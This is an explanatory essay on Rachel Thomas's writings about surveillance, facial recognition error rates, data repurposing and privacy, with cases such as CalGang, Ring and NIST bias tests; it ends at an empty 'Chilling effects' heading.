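# Rachel Thomas on surveillance, facial recognition and privacy

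## Who Rachel Thomas is and what she has written on surveillance

Rachel Thomas is a mathematician and data scientist who co-founded fast.ai, a non-profit that offers free online courses on building AI systems. Between 2018 and 2023 she also wrote and lectured on surveillance, meaning the systematic collection and use of information about people to monitor, sort or influence them. Her examples range from police facial recognition (software that compares an image of a face with stored images to identify someone or confirm their identity) to credit files and welfare questionnaires. She writes for a general audience and bases much of her argument on other people's research and reporting, so readers need to distinguish her own claims from those she quotes or endorses.

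### Career

Thomas earned a PhD in mathematics at Duke University in 2010. Two years later she was working as a quantitative analyst in energy trading when, as she recalls in *I was an AI researcher. Now, I am an immunology student* (2023), she became so captivated by machine learning that she moved across the country to San Francisco. According to the *About* page of her website, she was an early engineer and data scientist at Uber. In 2016 she founded fast.ai with Jeremy Howard. They thought a small, homogeneous group was making decisions about AI that affected everyone, and they set out to teach AI techniques to people outside that group.

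In August 2019 the University of San Francisco opened a Center for Applied Data Ethics with Thomas as its founding director. The University of San Francisco (2019) announced a $750,000 gift from Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the charity of Craigslist's founder, to pay for the first year. In *USF Launches New Center of Applied Data Ethics*, Thomas (2019) listed "increasing surveillance & erosion of privacy" among the problems that alarmed her most, alongside bias, disinformation, secretive predictive policing and unaccountable technology companies. She also asked whether it is dangerous to teach AI to more people if people misuse it, and answered that the danger lies in leaving the design of the technology to an exclusive group. Her answer doesn't address whether wider skill also makes facial recognition cheaper for anyone to build.

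Thomas later moved to Brisbane and became a professor of practice, a university post for practitioners, in the Centre for Data Science at Queensland University of Technology. Nickels (2023), in *ADM+S Affiliate recognised in 2023 Top 100 People in Artificial Intelligence*, still listed her in that post in October 2023, though she had already gone back to studying. In February 2023 Thomas explained the change by citing a new fascination with immunology. Thomas (2026), in *My friends all hate AI; I just joined an AI startup*, adds that she had burnt out after years of pushing back against companies with far more money and reach.

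After earning a master's degree in microbiology and immunology, Thomas announced in August 2026 that she had joined Answer.AI, the company that grew out of fast.ai, to work on AI in education. The newest entry in the *Archive* on her website, dated 20 October 2026, is titled "Update: I've returned to fast.ai".

### The writings, 2018 to 2023

The earliest of these pieces is *How Facebook Responded to Genocide in Myanmar vs. Financial Fine in Germany*, which Thomas posted in April 2018, the week after Mark Zuckerberg testified before the US Congress. Most of it is about hate speech. Thomas writes that Facebook hired 1,200 moderators in Germany when a new law threatened it with fines, but promised only "dozens" for Myanmar, years after activists there had first asked for help. She also takes up the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci's argument that a society has to protect data privacy collectively,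 as it does clean air.

Thomas published *Five Things That Scare Me About AI* in January 2019. The five are algorithms that leave people no way to get mistakes fixed, automation that lets everyone involved avoid responsibility, bias, the blind pursuit of metrics, and technology companies that answer to nobody. *Five Things* covers surveillance through its examples, including a Californian gang database and a predictive policing programme in New Orleans.

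In the same post, Thomas agrees with the AI researchers Jeff Dean and Andrew Ng that warnings about "sentient robots" are overblown and that other harms get too little attention. In a November 2025 look back at ten years of blogging, she wrote that she was still alarmed by the harms AI systems already cause in healthcare, employment and policing. A post she published in May 2023 is titled "The real risk of AI is how it concentrates power". Surveillance fits both concerns because it harms people now and gives more power to whoever holds the data.

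Her main statement on the subject is *8 Things You Need to Know about Surveillance* (2019), which Thomas published that August. It opens with Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras, whose footage more than 225 US police departments could then obtain through partnerships with the company. Thomas addresses it to people she often talks with, who are not much concerned about surveillance or who feel that its benefits outweigh its risks. In plain words, she tells them:

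1. Surveillance can help those in power to abuse human rights, and even to commit genocide.
2. Organisations often use data for something other than the purpose for which they collected it.
3. Data often contains errors, and the people concerned often have no means of correcting them.
4. Those who run surveillance systems typically answer to nobody.
5. Surveillance changes how people behave.
6. Surveillance does most harm to people who are already marginalised, such as immigrants, people of colour and people in poverty.
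7. Data privacy is a public good, so nobody can fully protect it alone.
8. People do not have to accept invasive surveillance, and campaigners have already stopped some of it.

These different kinds of claims need different kinds of support. A few well-documented historical cases are enough to show that surveillance *can* assist genocide. Claims 2 to 4, which use "often" and "typically", are about frequency. Striking cases are weaker evidence for these claims because journalists report failures but rarely report systems that work as intended. Claim 5 is about cause and effect. Claim 7 is Tufekci's, which Thomas quotes at length and adopts, and claim 8 is partly a call to action.

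Her own website now carries the same text under the title *How IBM Helped the Nazis and What That Teaches Us About Surveillance*, which emphasizes its first and most extreme claim. The new subtitle, "Why increasing surveillance doesn't keep us safer", is also a problem because nothing in the text measures safety. Thomas gives eight reasons for concern but never estimates how many crimes cameras or databases help to solve or deter. A reader who believes the benefits of surveillance outweigh the risks could accept all eight claims and still believe that.

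In November 2019 her centre held a Tech Policy Workshop, which Thomas (2020) describes in *6 Important Videos about Tech, Ethics, Policy, and Government*. The speakers included Brian Hofer, who helped draft San Francisco's ban on facial recognition; Kristian Lum, a statistician who studies predictive policing; and Tawana Petty, a community organiser from Detroit.

Those discussions led to *4 Principles for Responsible Government Use of Technology* (2020), in which Thomas urges governments to listen to local communities, to beware of non-disclosure agreements that hide what technology a city uses, to distinguish security from safety, and not to let companies decide policy questions as if they were details of product design. The distinction between security and safety comes from Petty, who told the workshop that Detroit's Project Green Light, which streams live video from more than 500 businesses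 to the police, made her feel less safe. Her alternative was to give residents chairs and encourage them to sit on their front porches, where neighbours can look out for one another. Her argument is about what safety consists of, so it would hold even if the cameras did reduce crime.

In January and February 2020 Thomas taught an evening course on data ethics to working professionals in San Francisco, and that August she released it free online. Her announcement, *Applied Data Ethics, a new free course* (2020), lists six lessons: disinformation, bias and fairness, ethical foundations and practical tools, privacy and surveillance, the Silicon Valley ecosystem, and algorithmic colonialism. The fourth lesson covers phone apps that track location, dating sites that sell intimate details, facial recognition in schools and unregulated police face databases. It also covers the use of surveillance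 to suppress dissent and to harm people who are already marginalised.

The course's *Syllabus* sets four required readings for that lesson. One is a *New York Times* investigation of location tracking by Jennifer Valentino-DeVries and colleagues. The other three are arguments:

- Alvaro Bedoya, a law professor, treats privacy as a civil right. In his account, those in power have repeatedly turned surveillance on people they regard as "less than", to keep them from gaining power.
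- Chris Gilliard, a critic of surveillance technology, contrasts "luxury surveillance", which people buy for themselves, with "imposed surveillance", which others force on them.
- Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer, argues that technical work has a moral character. He asks researchers to weigh the aims of the institutions that employ them, and to think twice before they accept military money.

Much of the thinking behind claim 6 comes from Bedoya and Gilliard. Rogaway's essay is included for the students, many of whom might one day build such systems. Gilliard's article was a late addition to the first, in-person version of the lesson. Thomas recommended it in the course forum's *Week 4* discussion, along with an NBC News investigation of Ring. Reporters interviewed 40 police agencies that had worked with the company for at least three months, and found little concrete evidence that the doorbells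 made neighbourhoods safer. The investigation is the most direct answer Thomas offered to people who believe in the benefits of surveillance. But it relies on what police told reporters about one product, so it doesn't establish whether cameras in general prevent crime.

The last item is a 20-minute talk that Thomas gave at Queensland University of Technology in late 2021. She published it in July 2023 as *AI and Power*, after what she describes as a wave of questions from friends about the new chatbots. By this time her emphasis had shifted. She argues that even if a system explains its decisions or is equally accurate for everyone, people still need recourse (a workable way to get a wrong decision changed) and a say in whether anyone should use the system at all. Her heading for police facial recognition is "Harmful if it doesn't work; Harmful if it works". A mistaken identification can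 get the wrong person arrested, and a correct one can expose a protester.

### What counts as surveillance

Thomas does not define surveillance in the August 2019 post, but her examples show that she uses the word broadly, for practices that don't need a camera. They include a census, a credit report, a list of suspected gang members, and the personal questions that officials ask a mother who applies for Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes.

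A thread that she posted in November 2021 comes nearer to a definition, presenting surveillance as a way of managing behaviour. In it she is summarising Paul Henman's 2004 paper, *Targeted! Population segmentation, electronic surveillance and governing the unemployed in Australia*, which treats surveillance as a form of governance. Henman studied how the Australian social security system pursued overpayments and fraud, distributed employment services and made some claimants work for their benefits. In each case officials divided claimants into groups and gave each group different services, opportunities and levels of scrutiny. If that is right, unequal surveillance is not an accident of careless policing, because such a system works partly by deciding whom to watch more closely.

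Other definitions are narrower. The University of Notre Dame's *Tech Ethics Animated*, which draws on the sociologist David Lyon, describes surveillance as persistent and unavoidable tracking of individuals in order to control them. That suits a prison or a police state but fits a credit bureau badly. The bureau sells its files to lenders and landlords and isn't particularly trying to control the people in them, but an error in a file can still lead to someone being refused a flat. The broader definition, with its "monitor, sort or influence", covers both cases. It also covers a great deal of ordinary record-keeping, so calling something surveillance does not by itself show that it is harmful.

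### How facial recognition works

The software first finds a face in a picture, then crops and straightens it. A neural network turns the crop into a template, a list of numbers that often has several hundred entries. Engineers train the network on many photographs until it produces similar templates for pictures of the same person and dissimilar ones for different people.

To compare two faces, the software calculates a similarity score from their templates. A common score is the cosine of the angle between them, *s* = (**x** · **y**) / (|**x**| |**y**|), where **x** and **y** are the templates written as lists of numbers. The score can run from −1 to 1, and a higher score means a closer resemblance. Someone has to choose a match threshold, the score above which the software reports a match. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches (reported matches between images of two different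 people) but misses more true ones. Poor light, ageing and family likeness make the scores of same-person and different-person pairs overlap, so no threshold removes both kinds of error.

The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini told Congress that facial recognition is used to identify or to verify a unique individual. Buolamwini (2019) counted face unlocking on Apple and Samsung phones as part of the technology's spread. Verification is a one-to-one match, in which the phone compares the face in front of it with the owner's stored template to check whether they match. Identification is a one-to-many search, in which police compare one face with a database to find possible matches.

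Some uses are hard to classify as verification or identification. In 2019, tenants of two Brooklyn apartment buildings opposed a face-scanning entry system, which the Algorithmic Justice League, founded by Buolamwini, gives as an example of verification. It is verification if tenants first present a key or a code, so that the system checks only that tenant's template. If the system compares each visitor with every enrolled tenant, it is doing identification on a small scale.

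The difference matters because more comparisons produce more errors. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons (an invented rate). A stranger who picks up a locked phone then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of opening it. But if police search a database of one million faces for a suspect who is not in it, the expected number of false matches is ten (*N* × *f*, where *N* is the size of the database and *f* is the false match rate). If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, which is above 99.99 per cent.

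Police can raise the threshold for large databases, but they will then miss more of the people they are looking for. Some systems apply no threshold and return the highest-scoring faces, leaving an officer to judge whether any of them is the right person. Either way, accuracy in verification is a poor guide to how a search will perform. Both tasks can use the same photographs, so an agency that photographed people to check their identity when they renewed a driving licence can later search all of those photographs for a suspect.

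## How collected data comes to harm people

The first four claims on Thomas's list, read in order, make one argument. An organisation collects data for one purpose, and somebody later uses it for another. Some of the data is wrong, and the people it describes often can't see or correct it. Collecting data therefore creates risks that aren't apparent from the original purpose. Repurposing and error can each do harm on their own. In the worst of her historical cases, the data was mostly accurate, and better data would have increased the harm.

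### Repurposing in the historical cases

Thomas names four cases. The United States used its 1940 census to help intern Japanese Americans. Killers in Rwanda used identity cards that the Belgian colonial government had introduced. Nazi Germany tabulated people on IBM punch-card machines, and China used a surveillance network to intern members of ethnic minorities in Xinjiang. The data did not contribute equally to each case, and a useful test of how much it contributed is whether the perpetrators could have found their victims without it.

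The historians William Seltzer and Margo Anderson used official records to show that in 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the army counts of Japanese Americans for small areas, and that in 1943 it gave the Treasury names and addresses of Japanese Americans in Washington, DC. The bureau had promised confidentiality when it took the census, but Congress lifted that protection less than two years later. The army removed about 120,000 people from the West Coast, roughly two-thirds of them citizens, mainly by posting orders that everyone of Japanese ancestry had to obey. The counts helped the army plan the removal and carry it out faster, but the policy did not depend on them.

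Belgium introduced identity cards in Rwanda in the 1930s that stated the holder's ethnic group, and governments after independence kept them. In 1994, militiamen at roadblocks demanded the cards and killed people whose cards identified them as Tutsi. Alison Des Forges, in her history *Leave None to Tell the Story* (1999), also describes killers who relied on local officials, neighbours and physical appearance. Killers had little need for the cards in villages where everyone knew each other, but at roadblocks, where they were stopping strangers, the cards often determined who died.

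Thomas writes most about IBM. She writes that its machines recorded concentration camp prisoners by category and cause of death, and that IBM and its subsidiaries serviced the machines at the camps. *Data Ethics*, a textbook chapter she co-wrote, quotes Edwin Black, whose *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001) made this history widely known.

Some of her details are wrong or need context. She writes that the German census of 1933 identified far more Jews than anyone had recognised. That census asked about religion and counted about 500,000 Jews, fewer than the 564,000 counted in 1925. The census did not ask about Jewish grandparents until 1939. The chapter also links the camps' punch-card code for Jews to six million deaths, but six million is the total for the whole Holocaust. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum estimates that the Nazis and their collaborators shot about two million of them and murdered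 about 2.7 million in killing centres, where the SS gassed most victims without registering them. The chapter quotes a Swiss judge who thought it reasonable to deduce that IBM's help had made Nazi crimes easier. The judge was deciding in 2004 whether a lawsuit by a Roma organisation could go ahead. Swiss courts later dismissed the suit because it was filed too late, without a trial of the facts.

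Historians still dispute how much the machines contributed. Black contrasts the Netherlands, which had a thorough population register and where the Nazis murdered about three-quarters of the Jews, with France, where records were patchier and they murdered about a quarter. Other historians point out that the Netherlands offered fewer places to hide and that Germany left southern France unoccupied until late 1942. Critics such as Michael Thad Allen argue that Black overrates the machines, since Nazi officials did much of their registration on paper. Black himself writes that the Holocaust would have happened without IBM, but he claims that automation made it larger and faster, and speed mattered a great deal to people trying to escape.

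Xinjiang comes closest to a case in which data enabled the abuse. In 2019 Human Rights Watch analysed a police app there and described a central system that flagged people for things like using too much electricity. Officials then investigated them and sent some to camps. No police force could look for signs like that among millions of people by hand. But the authorities built most of this network for monitoring, so it is a weak example of repurposing. A better example is the free health-check programme, which officials also used to collect DNA, according to a 2017 Human Rights Watch report.

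### Doorbell video and the police

Thomas's everyday example is Amazon's Ring doorbell. People buy one to see who is at the door, and the police then want the footage. In 2019 she wrote that police were streaming emergency-call information to Amazon, and that Amazon gave police scripts for talking about the programme. Citing an officer in Fresno County, she added that police could get video from the company if a homeowner refused to share it. Thomas gives only the officer's version, which Ring called false. According to AppleInsider, Ring told reporters that it released customer information only in response to a valid and binding legal demand.

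In January 2024 Ring withdrew the tool that police used to ask people in a neighbourhood for footage. Police Magazine (2024) noted that police could still use a warrant or subpoena, and that Ring might hand over video itself if someone faced imminent death or serious injury. The following year, Ring (2025) launched a similar tool, Community Requests, with Axon, a maker of police body cameras. Local police and fire departments use it to ask for video of an incident, and each camera owner decides whether to send any. The footage goes into the department's Axon account, and Ring tells owners that they can't retract or delete it afterwards. A plan to link the system with the police technology company Flock Safety was cancelled in February 2026 after a backlash over a Super Bowl advertisement in which a network of cameras finds a lost dog, but Fortune (2026) reported that Ring did not give the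 backlash as its reason.

A more important change began in the autumn of 2026, when Amazon started phasing in a new default form of encryption for Ring. Ring deletes its copy of the keys to a customer's videos after 24 hours, while the customer's devices keep theirs. After that, Ring says it can give police only account information and video files that are still encrypted, according to Gizmodo's *Ring Says Its New Encryption System Could Make It Harder for Police*. Fight for the Future's *Ring = ICE*, a campaign page that urges people to turn their cameras off at Halloween, calls this "a big security improvement". The group still objects to the partnership with Axon and to a newer feature that recognises faces at the door.

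The Ring case supports the claim that data collected for one purpose gets used for another, but it also shows that a company can make such reuse harder. Consent remains a problem, because the owner chooses whether to share a video while the neighbour or courier in it has no say. People other than the police may also misuse footage. TechSpot's *Ring rolls out new privacy-focused encryption* (2026) describes a $5.8 million settlement in 2023 with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, which said that a former employee had watched thousands of videos belonging to female customers. Amazon denied breaking the law.

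### Errors in gang files and credit reports

Thomas's most striking example of errors in collected data is CalGang, a database of suspected gang members that Californian police forces share. She reports that 42 people in it were less than a year old when police added them, and that 28 of these had supposedly admitted to being gang members. Both figures are in the California State Auditor's *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (2016).

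The auditors found the 42 people recorded as infants by running a computer check on all the records, which covered more than 150,000 people, so the 42 made up less than 0.03 per cent of the database. The auditors listed birthdates among the fields with questionable entries, so the 42 were probably older people with mistyped birthdates, not infants an officer had taken for gang members. The example is good evidence that nobody was checking the entries, but it is little help in estimating how many people police had wrongly listed.

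A smaller test in the same audit, which Thomas doesn't mention, is more useful. The auditors took 100 people whom four agencies had listed and checked 563 of the stated reasons against police files. The files did not support 131 of the reasons, or 23 per cent, and the agencies lacked adequate grounds for listing 13 of the 100 people at all. According to one entry from Sonoma County, a man had admitted gang membership when he was booked into jail, but the jail's own file showed that he had denied it. Four agencies are too few to estimate a statewide rate, but 13 people in 100 is much more worrying than 42 in 150,000.

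She also writes that there was no process for correcting mistakes or removing people. Thomas repeats in a 2020 lecture, *Ethics for Data Science*, that people "are added, but they're not removed". She is wrong about removal, because the software was supposed to delete a record after five years unless police added new evidence, and from 2011 more people left the database each year than entered it. She is nearly right about correction, since only 169 of the 33,431 removals in 2015 up to late November were manual deletions. The rest were expired records. Expiry sometimes failed too, because wrongly dated entries had set 257 people's records to last for more than another century.

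The audit also shows how errors can do more harm when data is reused for another purpose. Police officials told the auditors that being listed had little effect on anyone, since CalGang only pointed to other files. Yet three agencies admitted using it to screen people for jobs or military service, which its rules forbade, so someone listed by mistake could be turned down for a job.

California has since changed the system. In 2020, after prosecutors charged three Los Angeles officers with falsifying records, the state's attorney general blocked access to that department's entries, which made up nearly a quarter of the database's almost 80,000 names, according to LAist (2020). The California Department of Justice now oversees and audits CalGang, and its regulations exclude children under 13. The database had shrunk to 9,948 records by September 2025, though part of the drop came from agencies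 leaving the system rather than from corrections. People can contest a listing and, according to a California Legislature bill analysis, go to court if the police refuse to remove it.

Credit reports offer a better measure of how common errors are, because the FTC designed a study to find out. Citing that study, Thomas reports that 26 per cent of consumers had at least one mistake in their files and that 5 per cent had errors that "could be devastating". The FTC chose 1,001 participants to match the general public in demographics and credit scores. With a study associate's help, the participants reviewed 2,968 reports from the three national credit bureaus and disputed the errors they found. The FTC then compared their reports and scores before and after the disputes. The participants were volunteers, as the law firm Hunton notes, and the 26 per cent is the share who identified an error that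 might affect their score. The bureaus corrected an error for a smaller share, about one participant in five.

"Devastating" goes beyond what the FTC measured. The 5 per cent had errors that could make them pay more for products such as car loans and insurance. Only one person in 250, about four people in the sample, saw a score change by more than 100 points. A presentation on the Utah Legislature's website gives a lower error rate of 2.2 per cent because it counts reports instead of people. The 5 and 2.2 per cent figures can both be right, since each person has up to three reports and an error may appear in only one.

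But a credit score doesn't reflect every harm. Thomas describes a radio reporter, Bobby Allyn, who applied to rent a flat and discovered that the credit bureau TransUnion had wrongly listed him as having two felony firearms convictions. A landlord may turn someone away for that, whatever their score. Some errors are clearly devastating, and the FTC's figures don't show how many.

### Recourse and secrecy

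It took Allyn six weeks and more than a dozen phone calls to get the convictions removed, and the company did it only after he said he was a journalist. Most people can't do that, which is why Thomas emphasizes recourse. American credit law provides more of it than her example suggests. According to FTC testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, a lender or employer who turns someone down because of a credit report has to tell them, and they can then get a free copy and dispute it. In the FTC's study, four in five people who filed disputes got some change to their report. But insideARM reported that in a follow-up, most of those with unresolved disputes still believed something in their report was wrong.

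Arkansas had nothing comparable when it began using software to decide how much home care disabled people should receive. A programming error cut the hours of people with cerebral palsy or diabetes. Tammy Dobbs, who needs help to get out of bed, lost 20 hours of care a week and could get no explanation. A long court case exposed the error. Thomas says the algorithm's creator blamed the policymakers, who could in turn blame the programmers. She agrees with the researcher danah boyd that people have long used bureaucracy to evade responsibility and that algorithmic systems extend bureaucracy. Thomas adds that agencies often buy such systems to save money, but hearing appeals costs money.

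Thomas is persuasive about how organisations behave, but she leaves out one advantage of automation. Once the court case exposed the error in Arkansas, the state could fix it for everyone affected. Separate misjudgements by hundreds of caseworkers would have been harder to find and correct.

People can't seek recourse against a system they don't know exists. Thomas reports that Palantir, a data-analysis company, ran a programme with the New Orleans police for six years without city council members knowing. The Verge revealed in 2018 that the programme was for predictive policing, and that Palantir had supplied it free, so it never went through the city's usual purchasing process. Two weeks after the article, the city chose not to renew the contract.

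Contracts can also keep surveillance secret. At a 2019 workshop held by Thomas's centre, the law professor Elizabeth Joh discussed cell-site simulators, devices that help police locate a person's phone. According to Thomas, police signed non-disclosure agreements that required them to drop a case rather than reveal that they had used one. Joh objects because the law on police searches develops through court cases, and if defendants never learn of the device, no judge can rule on whether its use was lawful.

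In 2017, New York City voted to appoint a task force to examine the city's automated decision systems. Officials then repeatedly refused to give its members a basic list of the systems in use, saying the information was proprietary. Many members dissented from the final report and released their own. The city's reason for refusing looks weaker in hindsight, because a 2022 city law requires agencies to report each year on the algorithmic tools they use.

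We know of these cases because reporters, lawyers and dissenting members spoke up. Nobody can count the programmes that stayed secret, so the word "typically" in Thomas's claim about accountability may be too strong or too weak.

### Limits, correction and deletion

Nearly every country takes a census and very few have used one to round people up, so a sceptic can reply that such extreme cases prove little about ordinary data collection. But Thomas's argument doesn't require atrocities to be common, because a small chance of a catastrophe can justify precautions, just as fire regulations make sense for buildings that will probably never burn. Records can also outlast the government that made them. Rwandans had carried ethnic identity cards for about sixty years by the time of the 1994 genocide, and nobody who received one in the 1930s could have known how it would be used then. However, Thomas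 doesn't estimate how likely a catastrophe is, so her argument can't show that any particular collection does more harm than good.

The same records often have benefits too. Health officials need names and contacts to trace an infection, and a welfare office needs to know people's incomes in order to pay them. Civil rights enforcement depends on the same categories that make a database dangerous. The auditors could report that 65 per cent of the people in CalGang were Hispanic and about 20 per cent Black only because police had recorded race. Without that field, the disparity would have been much harder to prove.

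Thomas wants limits on data collection, not an end to it. When Covid-19 tracking came up in her 2020 lecture, she wanted any new measure to have a clear purpose and an expiry date. She contrasted this with the laws that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, which were still eroding privacy long afterwards. She also worried about people being quarantined by mistake.

Thomas's argument supports safeguards such as limits on use, ways to correct errors, and deletion, which protect against different harms. Correction helps someone whom police have wrongly listed as a gang member, but it would not have helped a Tutsi whose identity card was accurate. A legal limit on use lasts only until a legislature lifts it, as Congress did in 1942. Deletion is harder to reverse, which is the strength of Ring's new system, but it can also destroy records that someone needs to prove discrimination or challenge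 a decision. Deleting part of a record is also possible. After the genocide, Rwanda kept issuing identity cards but removed the line that stated the holder's ethnic group.

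## Facial recognition: harm from errors and harm from accurate use

Thomas objects to police facial recognition both when it makes errors and when it is accurate. In her 2021 talk, whose transcript she published in *The real risk of AI is how it concentrates power* (2023), she calls using the software to identify protesters unethical "whether or not it works". Her first argument depends on how often the software and its users make mistakes, while her second depends on what police do with a correct match, so correcting the mistakes would answer only the first.

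### Gender Shades and the test on Congress

Thomas's best-known evidence of errors concerns software that guesses whether a face is male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They sorted the faces by skin type, and a dermatologist made the final decisions. IBM's software was wrong about 0.3 per cent of lighter-skinned men and 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, where random guessing would be wrong about half the time. The other two products also did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of 20.8 per cent for Microsoft and 34.5 per cent for Face++. The researchers found the same pattern when they looked only at the South African photographs, which were more consistent. They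 made this check because poorer photographs from some African parliaments might have explained the gap.

All of this software chose between two categories. Identifying one person among millions is a different task, so we can't use the 65 per cent figure to estimate how often police will get the wrong person.

In her talk, Thomas also merges two audits by including Amazon among the companies in *Gender Shades*, though she had kept them apart in a 2020 lecture. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested Amazon's software in a follow-up, carried out in August 2018 and published in 2019, and found that it misclassified 31 per cent of the darker-skinned women. By the time of that test, the three original companies had released new versions. IBM had cut the gap between its best and worst results from 34 percentage points to 17, and Microsoft had cut its gap from 21 points to less than 2. So the IBM figure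 that Thomas quoted in 2021 was four years old, and the companies had shown that they could reduce the bias quickly once someone published it.

*Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes a test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) that was much closer to police work. The ACLU used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, at a cost of $12.33. The software falsely matched 28 members. Of these, 11 (nearly 40 per cent) were people of colour, who made up 20 per cent of Congress. An even spread would have given five or six, and a gap this large would arise by chance only once or twice in a hundred such tests. But the choice of arrest photographs may also have contributed to the gap. If they included a disproportionate number of people of colour, members of colour had more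 chances of a false match.

The test also shows how misleading a low error rate can be. The software made about 13.4 million comparisons to check all 535 members of Congress against the arrest photographs. About one comparison in 480,000 produced a false match, but those 28 false matches linked about one member in 19 to a stranger's photograph.

Amazon replied that the ACLU had left the match threshold at its default of 80 per cent, and that Amazon advised police to use at least 95. Later the same day it recommended 99, according to *About-Face*, a timeline by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. These are similarity scores, so 99 per cent doesn't mean that a match has a 99 per cent chance of being right. Thomas answers that Amazon wasn't instructing police to change the default either.

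She slightly overstates this. Gizmodo's *Defense of Amazon's Face Recognition Tool Undermined* quotes the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, the only police customer Amazon had acknowledged, as saying that it used no threshold. But Amazon's documentation recommended 99 per cent, and the company said it had worked with the office on the proper use of confidence levels. The office didn't follow the advice, and Amazon then defended the office. The office had a practical reason for ignoring the advice, since a correct match in one of its own examples scored 96.03 per cent and a 99 per cent threshold would have hidden the right person. Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition in 2020 and extended the suspension indefinitely the following year.

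### Error rates in large searches

The number of false matches grows with the size of the database. Software with a false match rate of 0.1 per cent would produce about 1,000 false matches when searching a million faces for someone who isn't among them.

The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* gives a real example of that rate. One algorithm falsely matched Black women 0.1 per cent of the time and Black men 0.025 per cent, against 0.01 per cent for white men. The association, which represents companies in the industry, emphasizes that all these rates are very low. They are low for unlocking a phone, but in a search of a million faces from the same group, they would produce about 1,000 false matches for a Black woman, 250 for a Black man and 100 for a white man. Real databases contain a mix of groups, and police can set a stricter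 threshold or look at only the top few candidates, so an officer would rarely see close to 1,000 faces.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tested the algorithm in that example. In 2019 NIST found that most algorithms performed differently across demographic groups, and that searches of FBI arrest photographs produced more false matches for African American women. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025, updated that December) gives newer results for searches of about 350,000 people's border photographs. NIST set the match threshold so that two in every 1,000 searches for East European women who weren't in the database gave a false match.

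In one of NIST's examples, the rate for West African women was about 19 times as high, or nearly four in 100 searches. In another, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, or roughly 40 in 100. The second gap is partly due to the database, which held more than three times as many East Asian as East European women. After adjusting for group size, NIST still estimated that one algorithm was about 60 times as likely to confuse two West African women as two East European women. With another algorithm, the rates for other groups were no more than three times the rate for East European women.

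NIST concludes that the leading algorithms are very accurate but generally still make more errors on some groups than on others. False matches are more common for women, for Asian and African faces, and for the old and the very young, even in good photographs. These findings support Thomas's first argument better than *Gender Shades* does because they concern identification. They also mean a police force can avoid much of the bias by choosing its software carefully.

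In 2025 the National Physical Laboratory reported that, at one setting, the facial recognition software in the UK's national police database returned false matches in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. According to *The Guardian*, police leaders had raised the threshold for a match after learning of the bias, which cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 per cent to 14 per cent. They lowered it again after forces complained of losing leads.

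### Wrongful arrests

No agency counts the wrongful arrests that begin with a false match, so the known cases come from journalists and lawsuits. By January 2025, *The Washington Post* had found eight in the United States. Seven of the people arrested were Black. Later reports bring the total to at least ten. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail after police in Fargo, North Dakota, wrongly linked her to a bank fraud there.

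Ten is a minimum, because police often don't tell defendants that a face search led to them, and an innocent person who accepts a plea bargain may never find out. It is still small compared with the number of searches. The FBI alone ran more than 4,000 a month in 2019, according to POGO.

People, as well as software, caused many of these errors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how police identified Christopher Gatlin from a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face and arrested him without corroborating evidence. Thomas gives another example in her 2020 lecture, from research at Georgetown University. New York police got no match for one suspect, decided that he resembled the actor Woody Harrelson, and searched with a photograph of Harrelson instead. A more accurate algorithm would not have fixed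 this, because the photograph was of the wrong person.

### Identifying protesters

Thomas's second argument is that facial recognition can do harm even when it is accurate. Snow had also warned in 2018 that an identification, "whether accurate or not", could lead to people losing their freedom, and Buolamwini told the podcast Design Matters that "accurate systems can be abused". American law recognises a similar harm. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership list, whose accuracy nobody disputed, because members whose names became public had lost jobs and faced threats.

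Thomas's main example is Baltimore in 2015. She writes that police used facial recognition on people protesting the death of Freddie Gray, a young Black man who died after being injured in police custody, and arrested protesters who had outstanding warrants. She reproduces a flyer from Geofeedia, a company that sold social media monitoring to police. The flyer describes officers running photographs from social media through facial recognition and arresting people directly from the crowd. Geofeedia had a reason to exaggerate in an advertisement, so the flyer is weak evidence of how many people police found this way.

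The Baltimore case also falls between police identifying someone they had filmed throwing a brick, which few people would object to, and police listing everyone who came to a march, which many would. The warrants in Baltimore may all have been valid, but police were checking people because they were at a protest. Someone with the same warrant who stayed at home ran less risk of arrest. That gives people a reason to stay away from protests, which is a harm even if every arrest was lawful. Thomas's argument is weaker when police are looking for someone they suspect of violence, as the FBI was when it used facial recognition to identify people who had attacked the US Capitol in January 2021. She doesn't say whether she would allow that.

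Immigration agents have since used facial recognition on a larger scale. In 2025 agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to photograph people they stopped and search for their faces in government databases. 404 Media, the news site that revealed the app, reported that people cannot refuse a scan and that the government can keep the photos for 15 years, including photos of citizens. Illinois said in a January 2026 lawsuit that agents had used the app more than 100,000 times. Congressman Bennie Thompson said ICE had told lawmakers that an agent could trust a match over a birth certificate, which would mean that a false match could put a citizen in detention.

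ICE also signed a contract with Clearview AI in September 2025, partly to identify people accused of assaulting officers. Clearview has built a search engine from billions of photographs on the web. In early 2026, people observing immigration raids said that agents had photographed their faces. An agent in Maine told one observer that she was going into a database of domestic terrorists, but the Department of Homeland Security denied having such a database.

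### Chilling effects

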